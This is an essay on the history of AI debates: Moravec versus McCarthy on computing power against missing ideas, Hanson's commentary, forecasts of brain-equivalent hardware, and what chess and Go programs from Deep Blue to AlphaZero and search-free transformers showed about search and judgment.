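Edward Feigenbaum, who had pioneered expert systems at Stanford, thought AI needed a large shared knowledge base. He told the symposium that researchers were stuck because they had to build so much before they could begin, and that a knowledge base would let newcomers move fast. Oliver Selfridge, who had been at the 1956 workshop, objected that children have hopes and motivations rather than infrastructure. McCarthy thought the idea might be a fundamental mistake.

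CYC did not become the foundation for other people's programs as it grew, as Feigenbaum's view implied it should. Pretrained language models did, and a student can now download one and adapt it to a new task in an afternoon. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, so Feigenbaum was right that machines needed far more knowledge, but wrong to expect people to encode it. At the same session, the linguist Karen Spärck Jones came closer to what happened. She suggested the web as a source, because it captures the results of many people's behavior, and asked whether to call that intelligence.

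Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory from 1972 to 1997, rejected the web as an explanation for the stall. He told the 2011 symposium that "what went wrong went wrong in the '80s," according to Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?*. The Kurzweil Library's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) adds that he partly blamed early attempts to commercialize AI, a drop in funding after the Cold War, and specialties such as neural networks. But the Cold War ended too late for that drop in funding to explain what went wrong in the 1980s.

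What researchers had neglected, Winston (2012), in *The Right Way*, argued, was the question of how humans differ from other primates. His answer was that people have an inner language in which they tell, understand and recombine stories. His program Genesis read short plot summaries in simple English and looked for themes. It found revenge in *Macbeth*, although the summary didn't contain the word:

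1. Macbeth murders Duncan, who is Macduff's friend.
2. A rule states that anyone who harms a person's friend harms that person, so Macbeth has harmed Macduff.
3. Another rule lets anger explain a killing if nothing else does, so Genesis connects this harm to Macduff's killing of Macbeth.
4. One harm has led to another with the roles reversed, which matches the definition of revenge that Winston's group had supplied.

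Genesis needed only sixteen commonsense rules for *Macbeth*, and similar rules worked on a summary of the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia. Winston's group concentrated on about two dozen stories.

Winston thought people know a great deal that nobody has ever written down. When a friend told him not to wear gloves while using a table saw, he understood why by imagining a glove caught in the blade. Language models easily answer questions like this, although his view implies that a machine that learns mainly from text should fail at them. They can also explain why a person can pull something with a string but not push it. In 2010, Minsky told NOVA that no machine he had heard of could do that. Many safety manuals warn against wearing gloves near a saw, so Winston's example was weaker than it looked, but the models also handle invented situations that no manual covers. Winston was right that language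 would be central, but his own program needed people to write its rules. In the slides for an August 2015 lecture, *The Story Understanding Story*, he was still asking why AI had made so little progress.

### Had researchers given up on the goal?

Nils Nilsson, who led work on the early mobile robot Shakey, thought that too many people had stopped trying to build human-level AI. His *Routes to the Summit*, written about fifty years after the workshop, compares AI to a mountain. Some climbers found their equipment so useful for problems in biology, business and defense that they left the climb for these "green valleys." Nilsson wanted the field to return to its original goal and expected it to need several routes. To measure progress, he had proposed an "employment test" in 2005, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do.

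Brooks disagreed about the history. In a 2018 essay, he wrote that general intelligence had always been the goal, even of researchers whose results looked narrow, and that it was simply very hard. He also wrote, in the same year that OpenAI trained its first GPT model, that the field was not at "any sudden inflection point."

Both men were partly right. Google researchers developed the transformer in 2017 mainly for translation, a specialized, practical application. But companies that openly aimed at general AI, notably OpenAI, turned it into a general-purpose system. Nilsson also made the best forecast in this group. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he predicted a return to programs with general, humanlike competence that would use specialized programs as tools, and current models use such tools.

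### Brooks's missing principle

In his 2001 essay, Brooks offered four possible reasons why models of living and intelligent systems worked less well than the systems themselves. Researchers might have a few settings wrong, their models might be too simple, they might lack computing power, or they might be missing something nobody had yet imagined. He gave the last possibility the most space, comparing it to the position of scientists who found a computer but had never heard of computation. They would probably have to reinvent the concept before they could explain the machine, although a good nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned it in a few days. Perception might also depend on an undiscovered principle, and finding it would let machines separate objects from their background, read facial expressions and recognize objects in general. In Edge's *A Talk with Rodney Brooks*, he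 admitted that this might be wishful thinking.

General object recognition arrived eleven years later without any such principle. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entrant. The network had eight layers of adjustable weights and learned by backpropagation from 1.2 million labeled photographs.

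Brooks had considered whether AI was held back by a wrong setting, and gave the example that neural networks might work better with five layers than with the usual three. He dismissed the idea because he thought somebody would have stumbled on it by then. LeCun's 1998 digit reader already had seven layers, but extending the method to photographs took far more computing. The 2012 network trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. On a 2001 desktop computer, perhaps a thousandth as fast, it would have taken about fifteen years. In his 2018 essay, Brooks described the new networks as the same in structure as those of thirty years earlier, only deeper. He credited their success to much more computing power, a change to how each unit responds to its input, and training in stages.

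### Who paid

Much of the money for the revival of neural networks came from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that governments and private donors support. In 2004 it started a program, led by Hinton, for a small group including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. CIFAR chose people and let them pick their own problems, much as McCarthy proposed two years later. When the organizers of a leading conference rejected a workshop on deep learning in 2007, the group used CIFAR money to hold its own. The labeled photographs came from Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet project, which had grants from Google and Microsoft.

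Winston's approach had funding too, so lack of support can't be the whole reason that symbolic work on common sense fell behind. The record for his 2011 paper on stories, *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis*, lists the National Science Foundation, the Navy, the Air Force and DARPA, the successor to ARPA, as funders.

The best defense of the pioneers is that they gave good advice about how to support research, even though they often backed the wrong research. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, including long periods when most of the field considered them a dead end, partly because of Minsky's book. He was the kind of researcher Minsky said AI needed, someone who pursued his own ideas and ignored what was popular. A committee of AI's founders might well have turned him down, which lends some support to McCarthy's distrust of committees.

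However, perseverance alone explains little. Lenat worked on CYC from 1984, and Winston had been using Shakespeare's plots to study analogy since about 1980. Both were as stubborn as Hinton but achieved much less. This is consistent with McCarthy's odds, by which nineteen of his twenty fellows would not make a breakthrough.

His model also fits the work up to 2012 better than later work. Google and OpenAI paid for most of the early large language models, and in 2019 Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, although Minsky had told NOVA that companies could no longer start projects that would take ten years to pay off. GPT-3 had 31 authors, who trained it on a cluster of processors that Microsoft provided.

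## How did Hans Moravec argue that speed was the obstacle, and how did McCarthy answer?

Moravec came to disagree with McCarthy while he was McCarthy's doctoral student at Stanford. His project was a cart that had to find its way around obstacles using a television camera. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer took several minutes to process each picture. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) blamed AI's disappointing progress on computers like this one, which he thought were about a million times too weak. McCarthy replied in writing within three weeks.

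### A million PDP-10s

Moravec got his figure by comparing the PDP-10 with human vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated what it carries as a picture of a million points, or pixels.
2. Neurons near the retina apply simple operations, such as detecting edges, to the whole picture at once. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer that performs one such operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand of them on each picture.
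3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 1,000,000 × 1,000 × 10, or 10 billion pixel operations a second.
4. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million pixels, which is 6,250 pixel operations a second.

10,000,000,000 ÷ 6,250 = 1,600,000

A program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. Moravec reduced his estimate by a factor of about ten to allow for this, and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. The second step is the weakest because it assumes the rest of the visual system does the same kind of work as the part near the retina.

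Moravec's estimate for the whole nervous system started from 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. That gave 40 trillion bits of change a second, compared with at most 10 million for the PDP-10. He called the difference a factor of about a million, though it is closer to four million.

### "With enough power anything will fly"

Moravec compared AI with the invention of the airplane. Birds and bats had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but it was "heartbreakingly difficult" with a weak engine. With a strong enough engine, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can learn aerodynamics by improving bad airplanes. He argued that faster computers would likewise let researchers build crude programs, compare them by experiment and use them to help design better ones.

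He also thought intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, since evolution had produced it more than once. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked bowl. After many failed attempts, it wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

The history of flight helps Moravec less than he thought. Samuel Langley's full-sized airplane of 1903 had a 52-horsepower engine and crashed into the Potomac twice. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, because they had worked out how to control an aircraft. But they learned this by testing gliders and wings, which supports Moravec's view that AI needed more experiments.

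Moravec's most serious charge was that weak machines distorted research. He said researchers spent years looking for shortcuts that might not exist, and avoided saying that their computers were too small because they feared losing their funding. He also complained of "scientific snobbery." He wrote that many of the field's most influential people wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where they could discover laws of intelligence, and looked down on engineering. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had searched for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. He named nobody, but the description fits McCarthy well.

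### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) fill about a page. He first doubted that speed would be enough, writing that there was no guarantee that the current ideas in AI could produce human-level intelligence or vision "with even a billion times the present processing power," which was a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary. He also doubted that more speed was needed, since he thought present computers, programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision."

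These are the missing-ideas claim and the adequacy claim, which McCarthy made here thirty years before his article for laymen. But he then conceded, as he did not in that article, that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power Moravec proposes." All three statements can be true, because a computer fast enough to run a program may be too slow to help anyone discover it. McCarthy's "perhaps" also suggests that Moravec's figures for vision had made some impression on him.

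Several of McCarthy's other comments were about biology. Moravec had written that neural networks must have overwhelming advantages, since nearly all animals have them. McCarthy called this fallacious as an argument for using them in machines, because evolution can't reach every possible design. He added that he might have misunderstood, and that Moravec might only be comparing nerves with hormones, which is what the passage does. He also called Moravec's speculation about battles of wits between sperm whales and giant squid "far out."

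McCarthy objected most strongly to Moravec's statement that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems," which he called "simply false." He tested it with Moravec's own numbers. If analyzing a picture completely takes a thousand operations, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, the analysis takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy expected the newer KL-10 to take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it.

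This is a good argument against the sentence McCarthy was attacking. A slow computer can't stop anyone from running a known procedure once over a weekend. Nobody had done so because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply, or how to get from their results to a description of the scene. (Memory was a further obstacle, since a million pixels at eight bits each would nearly fill the PDP-10's main memory.)

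The argument doesn't show that researchers could have discovered the procedure on a PDP-10. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revised version of the essay, Moravec (1976) described how slow machines hindered his own work. He often had to wait hours, while the cart's program processed tens of pictures, to learn whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower, so a test would have taken days or weeks. At 44 hours a picture, a test on twenty pictures takes 37 days, and a researcher can run about ten tests a year. The network that won the 2012 photograph contest learned from 1.2 million pictures, and going through them once at 44 hours each would take about 6,000 years.

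Moravec kept the sentence about brute force word for word in the revised essay, but he softened another. He had been confident that people could build intelligence "in short order," and now expected it to take about as long as other technological achievements.

The two men stayed on good terms. McCarthy (1980) wrote in a letter of reference that computer scientists had wanted a vehicle like the cart for almost twenty years, and that Moravec's program was the first to steer one around ordinary objects. He praised Moravec for carefully making his programs run as fast as possible. In 2002, however, he called Moravec, like Kurzweil, a "cheer leader" for AI in *The Reality Club* (McCarthy and Sawyer, 2002). He had just criticized Kurzweil for making predictions without working on the technical problems, a complaint that was hardly fair to Moravec.

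### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI hadn't improved as computers did because AI researchers hadn't received the improvements. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that computer power in general grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Brooks later described much the same pattern from the mid-1970s on.

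In the 1950s the few AI centers had some of the largest computers in existence. Budgets then shrank and the number of researchers grew, so falling prices gave the field more computers rather than faster ones. In the 1970s researchers used PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought a VAX for about $100,000, and by the mid-1980s a researcher could have a Sun-3 workstation for about $10,000, but both still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, take dictation and drive across the country.

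The plateau was probably less flat than Moravec suggested. In his 1976 essay, he estimated that sharing a PDP-10 left each user with about a tenth of its power, so a private 1-MIPS workstation gave a researcher considerably more. But a tenfold improvement is small next to a hundred-thousandfold one. If Moravec was even roughly right, we can infer little from the failures of those decades about what the same researchers could have done with the best computers of the time. The failures don't refute McCarthy either, since he thought 1 MIPS was enough and the programs were wrong.

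### Hanson's question

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked Moravec what exactly the plateau explained. Robin Hanson was then a health policy researcher at Berkeley and later became known as an economist. He wrote that if progress depends on the computer a typical researcher has, AI would advance faster if someone gave supercomputers to a few researchers and fired the rest. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If progress depends on the fastest computer any researcher has, Hanson argued, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had a fast one.

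Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had enough money for a supercomputer. A lesser reason, he said, was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need one. A few laboratories did get the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of small processors. Moravec spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot program on one with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the computer already on his desk.

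He also worked out what firing people would achieve. Suppose that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that each of 1,000 researchers starts with 100 MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. They need a million times more power, which is about twenty doublings, so they have to wait until year 20. Fewer researchers with bigger computers would have enough power sooner:

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year when it is sufficient |
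|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in fourteen years. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." He still called computer power the "pacing factor" under current conditions, but he agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked a rule for how discoveries depend on both people and machines. If extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

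By this point Moravec had moved fairly close to what McCarthy conceded in 1976. Both accepted that faster computers would help and that discoveries would still be needed, but they disagreed about whether computer power or discoveries were scarcer. Moravec also said that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would decide to give its researchers far more computer power. Microsoft later did this for OpenAI, and the situation of GPT-3's 31 authors roughly resembles one of the lower rows of the table. But they didn't have to make all the discoveries themselves, because thousands of other people had spent decades developing neural networks.

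Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Chess, speech and image analysis had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to be limited by computing. They worked instead on problems that seemed to be limited by how much knowledge people had put into their programs. Hanson questioned whether progress on those problems should follow the speed of computers.

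Moravec said that McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He thought the unconscious part needed trillions of operations a second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. This left open how a machine would get the knowledge, and when Hanson asked again, Moravec said he hoped a commercial robot industry would gather it.

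Language models eventually acquired it from text, which took both a suitable learning method and a lot of computing power. Hanson was therefore right that faster computers alone would not have helped the programs of 1998. Moravec was also right that a lack of computing power could limit a field even if the people in it thought otherwise.

Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, offered a counterexample in the same discussion. Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasized how many logical inferences its computers could make each second, but "not much came out of it." Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse, with a brain a thousandth the size of a human's, to think like a person, and computers had fallen short of human brainpower by a far larger factor, a hundred million. This is a fair defense of scale, but the Japanese project shows that a computer can be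 fast at operations that do little to produce intelligence.

### How good were the forecasts?

Moravec revised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the 1980s he started again from the retina. It seems to detect edges and movement at a million points ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

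1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec extended this to the whole brain by counting neurons. In the 1990s he used volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

| Date | Basis | Operations a second | Forecast for the hardware |
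|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Vision and the switching of neurons | About 10¹² | $1 million by 1986 |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ | $10 million before 2010, $1,000 by 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 in the 2020s |

The 1988 forecast is given here as quoted in Hal Finney's mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). Moravec later remembered the price of the smaller machine as $10,000.

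The brain may well need more computing power than Moravec thought. Anders Sandberg, who also commented on the 1998 paper, estimated 10¹⁶ operations a second by counting the signals between groups of neurons. He thought the retina was too unusual to represent the whole brain. But if computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. The forecasts depended more on how fast the price of computing would fall.

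The 1976 forecast was much too early. It assumed that computing would become a thousand times cheaper in ten years. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. That is about $600,000 per trillion operations a second, so the price he had wanted by 1986 arrived well over a decade late. The same machine met the 1988 forecast for a $10 million computer about six years early, but nobody had a human-level program to run on it.

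The forecast for the 2020s has been the most accurate. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), the essayist Gwern called Moravec's prediction about cheap hardware "remarkably accurate." In January 2025 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second. Its list price of $1,999 is close to $1,000 in 1998 money. But the card reaches that speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and an ordinary processor is far slower. Moravec also thought a humanlike machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, but the card has about 32,000.

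Moravec was wrong about who would use the hardware first. In 1998 he thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available." Companies now spend far more than that to train a single model. His comparison didn't allow for this because he estimated only the computing power needed to run a humanlike mind, although he expected large computers at a factory to do the training and robots to receive copies of the result.

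Moravec also dismissed neural networks, the method that made the hardware useful. In his exchange with Sandberg, he wrote that more specialized designs seemed "much superior" to them for robots. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him, reports that he had not taken Hinton's work seriously, although they had worked along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. He had expected engineers to build advanced AI from modules they programmed themselves. So he was right that computing power mattered more than McCarthy thought, but the idea for how to use it had to come from someone else.

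In a prediction that Finney quoted in 1999, Moravec said human-level AI would arrive by 2040. Handley (2026) reports in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* that Moravec now thinks progress has been faster than expected.

AI hasn't developed by the route Moravec expected, in which commercial robots would slowly gain the abilities of lizards, then mice, monkeys and people. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were flooding, with theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the highest peaks. Language models learned to prove theorems and hold conversations without bodies, while robots fell behind. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* describes robots that struggle to untangle cables or chop vegetables. In September 2026 the Chinese company Spirit AI reported a 90 percent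 success rate on simple tasks in structured living rooms, according to International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026). Moravec seems to have been right that hand-eye coordination is among the hardest abilities for computers to gain, though he had expected AI to gain it before it could reason like a person.

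## Which side did chess and Go bear out?

McCarthy thought chess could do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics. Chess experiments are cheap, and researchers can compare a program with human players of every strength. He took the fruit fly analogy from the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod and repeated it for decades, while also making predictions about chess and Go. Because he chose these games and put his predictions in writing, the games are a good test of his side of the argument with Moravec.

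### How a program searches

A chess program traditionally chooses its move by *tree search*. It lists its own moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on until it has to stop. It scores the final positions with a rough formula and works backward, assuming that each player picks their best move.

McCarthy's 1978 draft for *Collier's Encyclopedia* describes a program by a chess master that considered only the seven most plausible moves at each turn. Looking four turns ahead still gave it 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions, and the master hadn't noticed that most of them didn't need to be examined.

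The alpha-beta procedure skips the unnecessary ones. In McCarthy's own example, the first player chooses between moves A and B, and the numbers show how good each result is for the second player:

| Move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 9 | not examined | not examined |

After A, the second player can get 8 at most. After B, the first reply gives the second player 9, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth. Skipping such replies cuts the master's 2,401 positions to 97 if the program always happens to try the best moves first. McCarthy joked that all human players use the procedure, whether they realize it or not. He thought programs probably lacked other features of human play that would seem just as obvious once somebody pointed them out.

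### What he predicted about chess

In 1973 the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill published a critical report on AI for the British government's science funders. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published the next year, McCarthy wrote that master-level chess "will require more than just improving the present methods of searching trees." He thought a program would have to recognize the patterns that players call chess ideas. It would also have to solve a simplified problem, such as how a rook and an advanced pawn can work together, and apply the answer to the real position. It would probably have to divide a position into parts as well, and he was certain that a Go program would have to do so.

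This prediction proved wrong within about three years. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open and earned a master's rating by searching hundreds of thousands of positions per move on an extremely fast computer. McCarthy still lost £250 in 1978 on a bet that a program would beat the Scottish master David Levy by then. In his encyclopedia draft of April 1978, he wrote that the improvement was "not as good as it looks" and made a new prediction: "Champion level play without excessive computation will require new ideas."

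With the words "without excessive computation", he retreated from claiming that programs couldn't do something to claiming that they couldn't do it efficiently. The new claim was harder to refute because he didn't say how much computation was excessive. Asking about computation was still fair, since he had always valued chess for what it might reveal about thinking.

By 1989, McCarthy thought it plausible that existing techniques and faster hardware would beat the world champion within ten years (*Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, 1989), and a computer did so in eight. Others in AI were less accurate. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, recalls telling his students in 1996 that it would take many years. But McCarthy also wrote that people searched far more efficiently than programs did, and that improvements by "factors of thousands and even millions" were still to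 come.

McCarthy had an example of both points. In 1974 Hans Berliner used a certain endgame position to argue that programs needed a global strategy. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) reports asking entrants in the world computer championship to try it. Every program solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds, using tables to avoid analyzing the same position twice. A person solves it by deciding to walk the white king around the pawns and capture one. Black's king has to stay within a set of eight squares to stop another pawn from becoming a queen, so its exact moves don't matter. McCarthy pointed out that a person would find the problem no harder if the white king started farther away and needed fourteen moves instead of ten.

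### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It had 480 special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, credited the progress of computer chess to "a handful of good ideas," stored openings and endings, careful scoring, and "especially a ten-million-fold increase" in the move sequences a machine could explore. He rated Deep Blue's chips at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly use his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, so he took the match result as support for his estimate for the brain. The support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency.

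In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) drew the opposite lesson. He thought Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player because researchers understood so little. He complained that chess programmers had given up selecting promising moves around 1969, had stopped rejecting a move because a similar one had failed, and had never learned to divide a position into parts. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation.

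The two men measured computation differently. A grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, according to DeepMind (2018), so Deep Blue was enormously wasteful if you count moves. Moravec counted the work that neurons do on each of those moves, which could be vast. The match couldn't show which measure was right.

In their slides for the Hot Chips conference, Deep Blue's designers called chip speed "secondary" to fitting all the chess knowledge they could find onto one chip. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, added that speed remained important. Between Deep Blue's loss to Kasparov in 1996 and its win in 1997, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of its time on the formula for scoring positions.

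In the 2007 revision of his article for laymen, McCarthy still wrote that beating a world champion by brute force and reliable known rules required examining 200 million positions a second. A year earlier, Deep Fritz had beaten the champion Vladimir Kramnik on a computer that examined 8 million positions a second. McCarthy had underestimated how much programs had improved at searching, which was the kind of progress he had been asking for.

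### Go and the missing idea

McCarthy expected Go to show the limits of brute force. A player may have up to 361 moves, compared with about 40 in chess. He said people cope by dividing the board into groups of stones, analyzing each group and considering how the groups interact. In 1997 he called this approach "absolutely necessary for Go," and in 2007 he called the failure to program it a "scandalous weakness."

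He was right that the methods used in chess would not be enough. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist found successful rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn them. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explain how DeepMind's AlphaGo did it:

1. A *policy network* studied 30 million positions from games between people. It learned to predict the move the player had chosen, and was right 57 percent of the time.
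2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and became more likely to choose moves that led to wins.
3. A *value network* learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself.
4. During a game, AlphaGo searched mainly the moves that the first policy network considered likely. It judged the positions it reached with the value network and by quickly playing the game out to the end, then chose the move it had explored most.

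The policy network narrowed the search, and the value network reduced how deep it had to go. With no search, the improved policy network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. Training took about a month on 50 graphics cards. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

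Nobody had programmed AlphaGo to divide the board into groups. Its networks took in the whole 19-by-19 board as a picture. Their early layers looked at small patches and later layers combined the results, which is a little like what McCarthy described, but the program never searched each group separately. McCarthy had considered the idea indispensable for thirty years, but it turned out that people didn't have to supply it.

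In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a reliable way to beat KataGo, a stronger successor to AlphaGo. They got it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. A player who thinks in groups of stones would see the threat at once, so McCarthy had identified a real ability that KataGo lacked, even though it could beat any professional without it.

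### AlphaZero's expensive judgment

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human games. Its network started with random weights and played against itself. At each move, a search improved on the network's first suggestion, and training then made the network more likely to suggest what the search had found.

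In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero still dominated with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much time as AlphaZero. With a tenth of the time, chess24 points out, AlphaZero was making better decisions after examining one ten-thousandth as many positions.

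This looks like what McCarthy had asked for, but AlphaZero did far more work on each position. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, put the cost of running its network once at 1.77 billion operations:

60,000 × 1.77 billion ≈ 10¹⁴ operations a second

That equals Moravec's estimate for the whole human brain and is about 35 times his figure for Deep Blue. Stockfish's 44 processor cores probably managed a few hundred billion instructions a second. AlphaZero therefore examined far fewer positions than Stockfish but did several hundred times as much arithmetic, whereas McCarthy had predicted less computation as well as less search.

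Training AlphaZero took much more computing power than playing its matches. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated the practice games while 64 newer ones trained the network. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, says training took nine hours for chess and thirteen days for Go. Generating the practice games on the four chips AlphaZero used in its matches would have taken about fifteen months for chess and 44 years for Go.

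### Playing without search

McCarthy's claim that understanding can replace search has since had a more direct test. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion examples. To play, the model estimates the value of each legal move and chooses the best, without considering any replies.

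Against people in fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Chess ratings use the *Elo* scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among programs, whose ratings are not comparable with human ones:

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
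| Leela Chess Zero, a program modeled on AlphaZero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, which supplied its training data | – | 2711 |

Learned judgment is enough to beat nearly all human players, but search still adds more than 400 rating points. The judgment also came from examples that Stockfish labeled using search, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor.

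Monroe and Chalmers soon got slightly better play with about one-thirtieth of the computation. In chess, a bishop in one corner can matter more to the opposite corner than to the next square, so they let their network learn a separate relationship for each pair of squares. Replacing a simpler encoding of position with this one improved a small network's prediction of good moves more than making the network twice as large would have. McCarthy would have recognized this as a case of a better representation replacing a bigger machine.

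Their largest network also found the right move in a position where brute-force search failed. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but could build a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. The network assigned a probability of 93 percent to the one move that saved the game. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself.

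Describing this as playing "without search" may be slightly misleading, though. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined an earlier Leela network and found that its internal activity encoded its next move and often the move it would make after the opponent's reply, so the network seems to do some looking ahead internally.

### A modern program on a 1994 computer

Another experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), kept the search but simulated slower computers to estimate how old a machine could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, played about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. The experiment limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, then used old benchmarks to match those limits to computers from different years.

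Slowed to 68 MIPS, Stockfish still matched Kasparov's rating of 2850. A 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. So with better software, an ordinary computer could have matched the champion three years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer did. On a 75-megahertz Pentium, a chip of similar speed, Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 positions a second, roughly one thirty-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. McCarthy's forecast of gains "of thousands and even millions" was sound. Some of the gain comes from spending little or no time on most moves that look unpromising, a habit he had wanted programmers to recover.

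But a typical research machine in 1977 ran at 1 MIPS, and going down to that from the 68 MIPS of 1994 means halving the speed six times. In tests of another program, Houdini 3, six halvings over a similar range lowered its rating by 928 points in all. Subtracting that from 2850 gives about 1900, the level of a strong club player. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the best search programs of the 2010s, running on a PDP-10, would not have come close to beating a champion.

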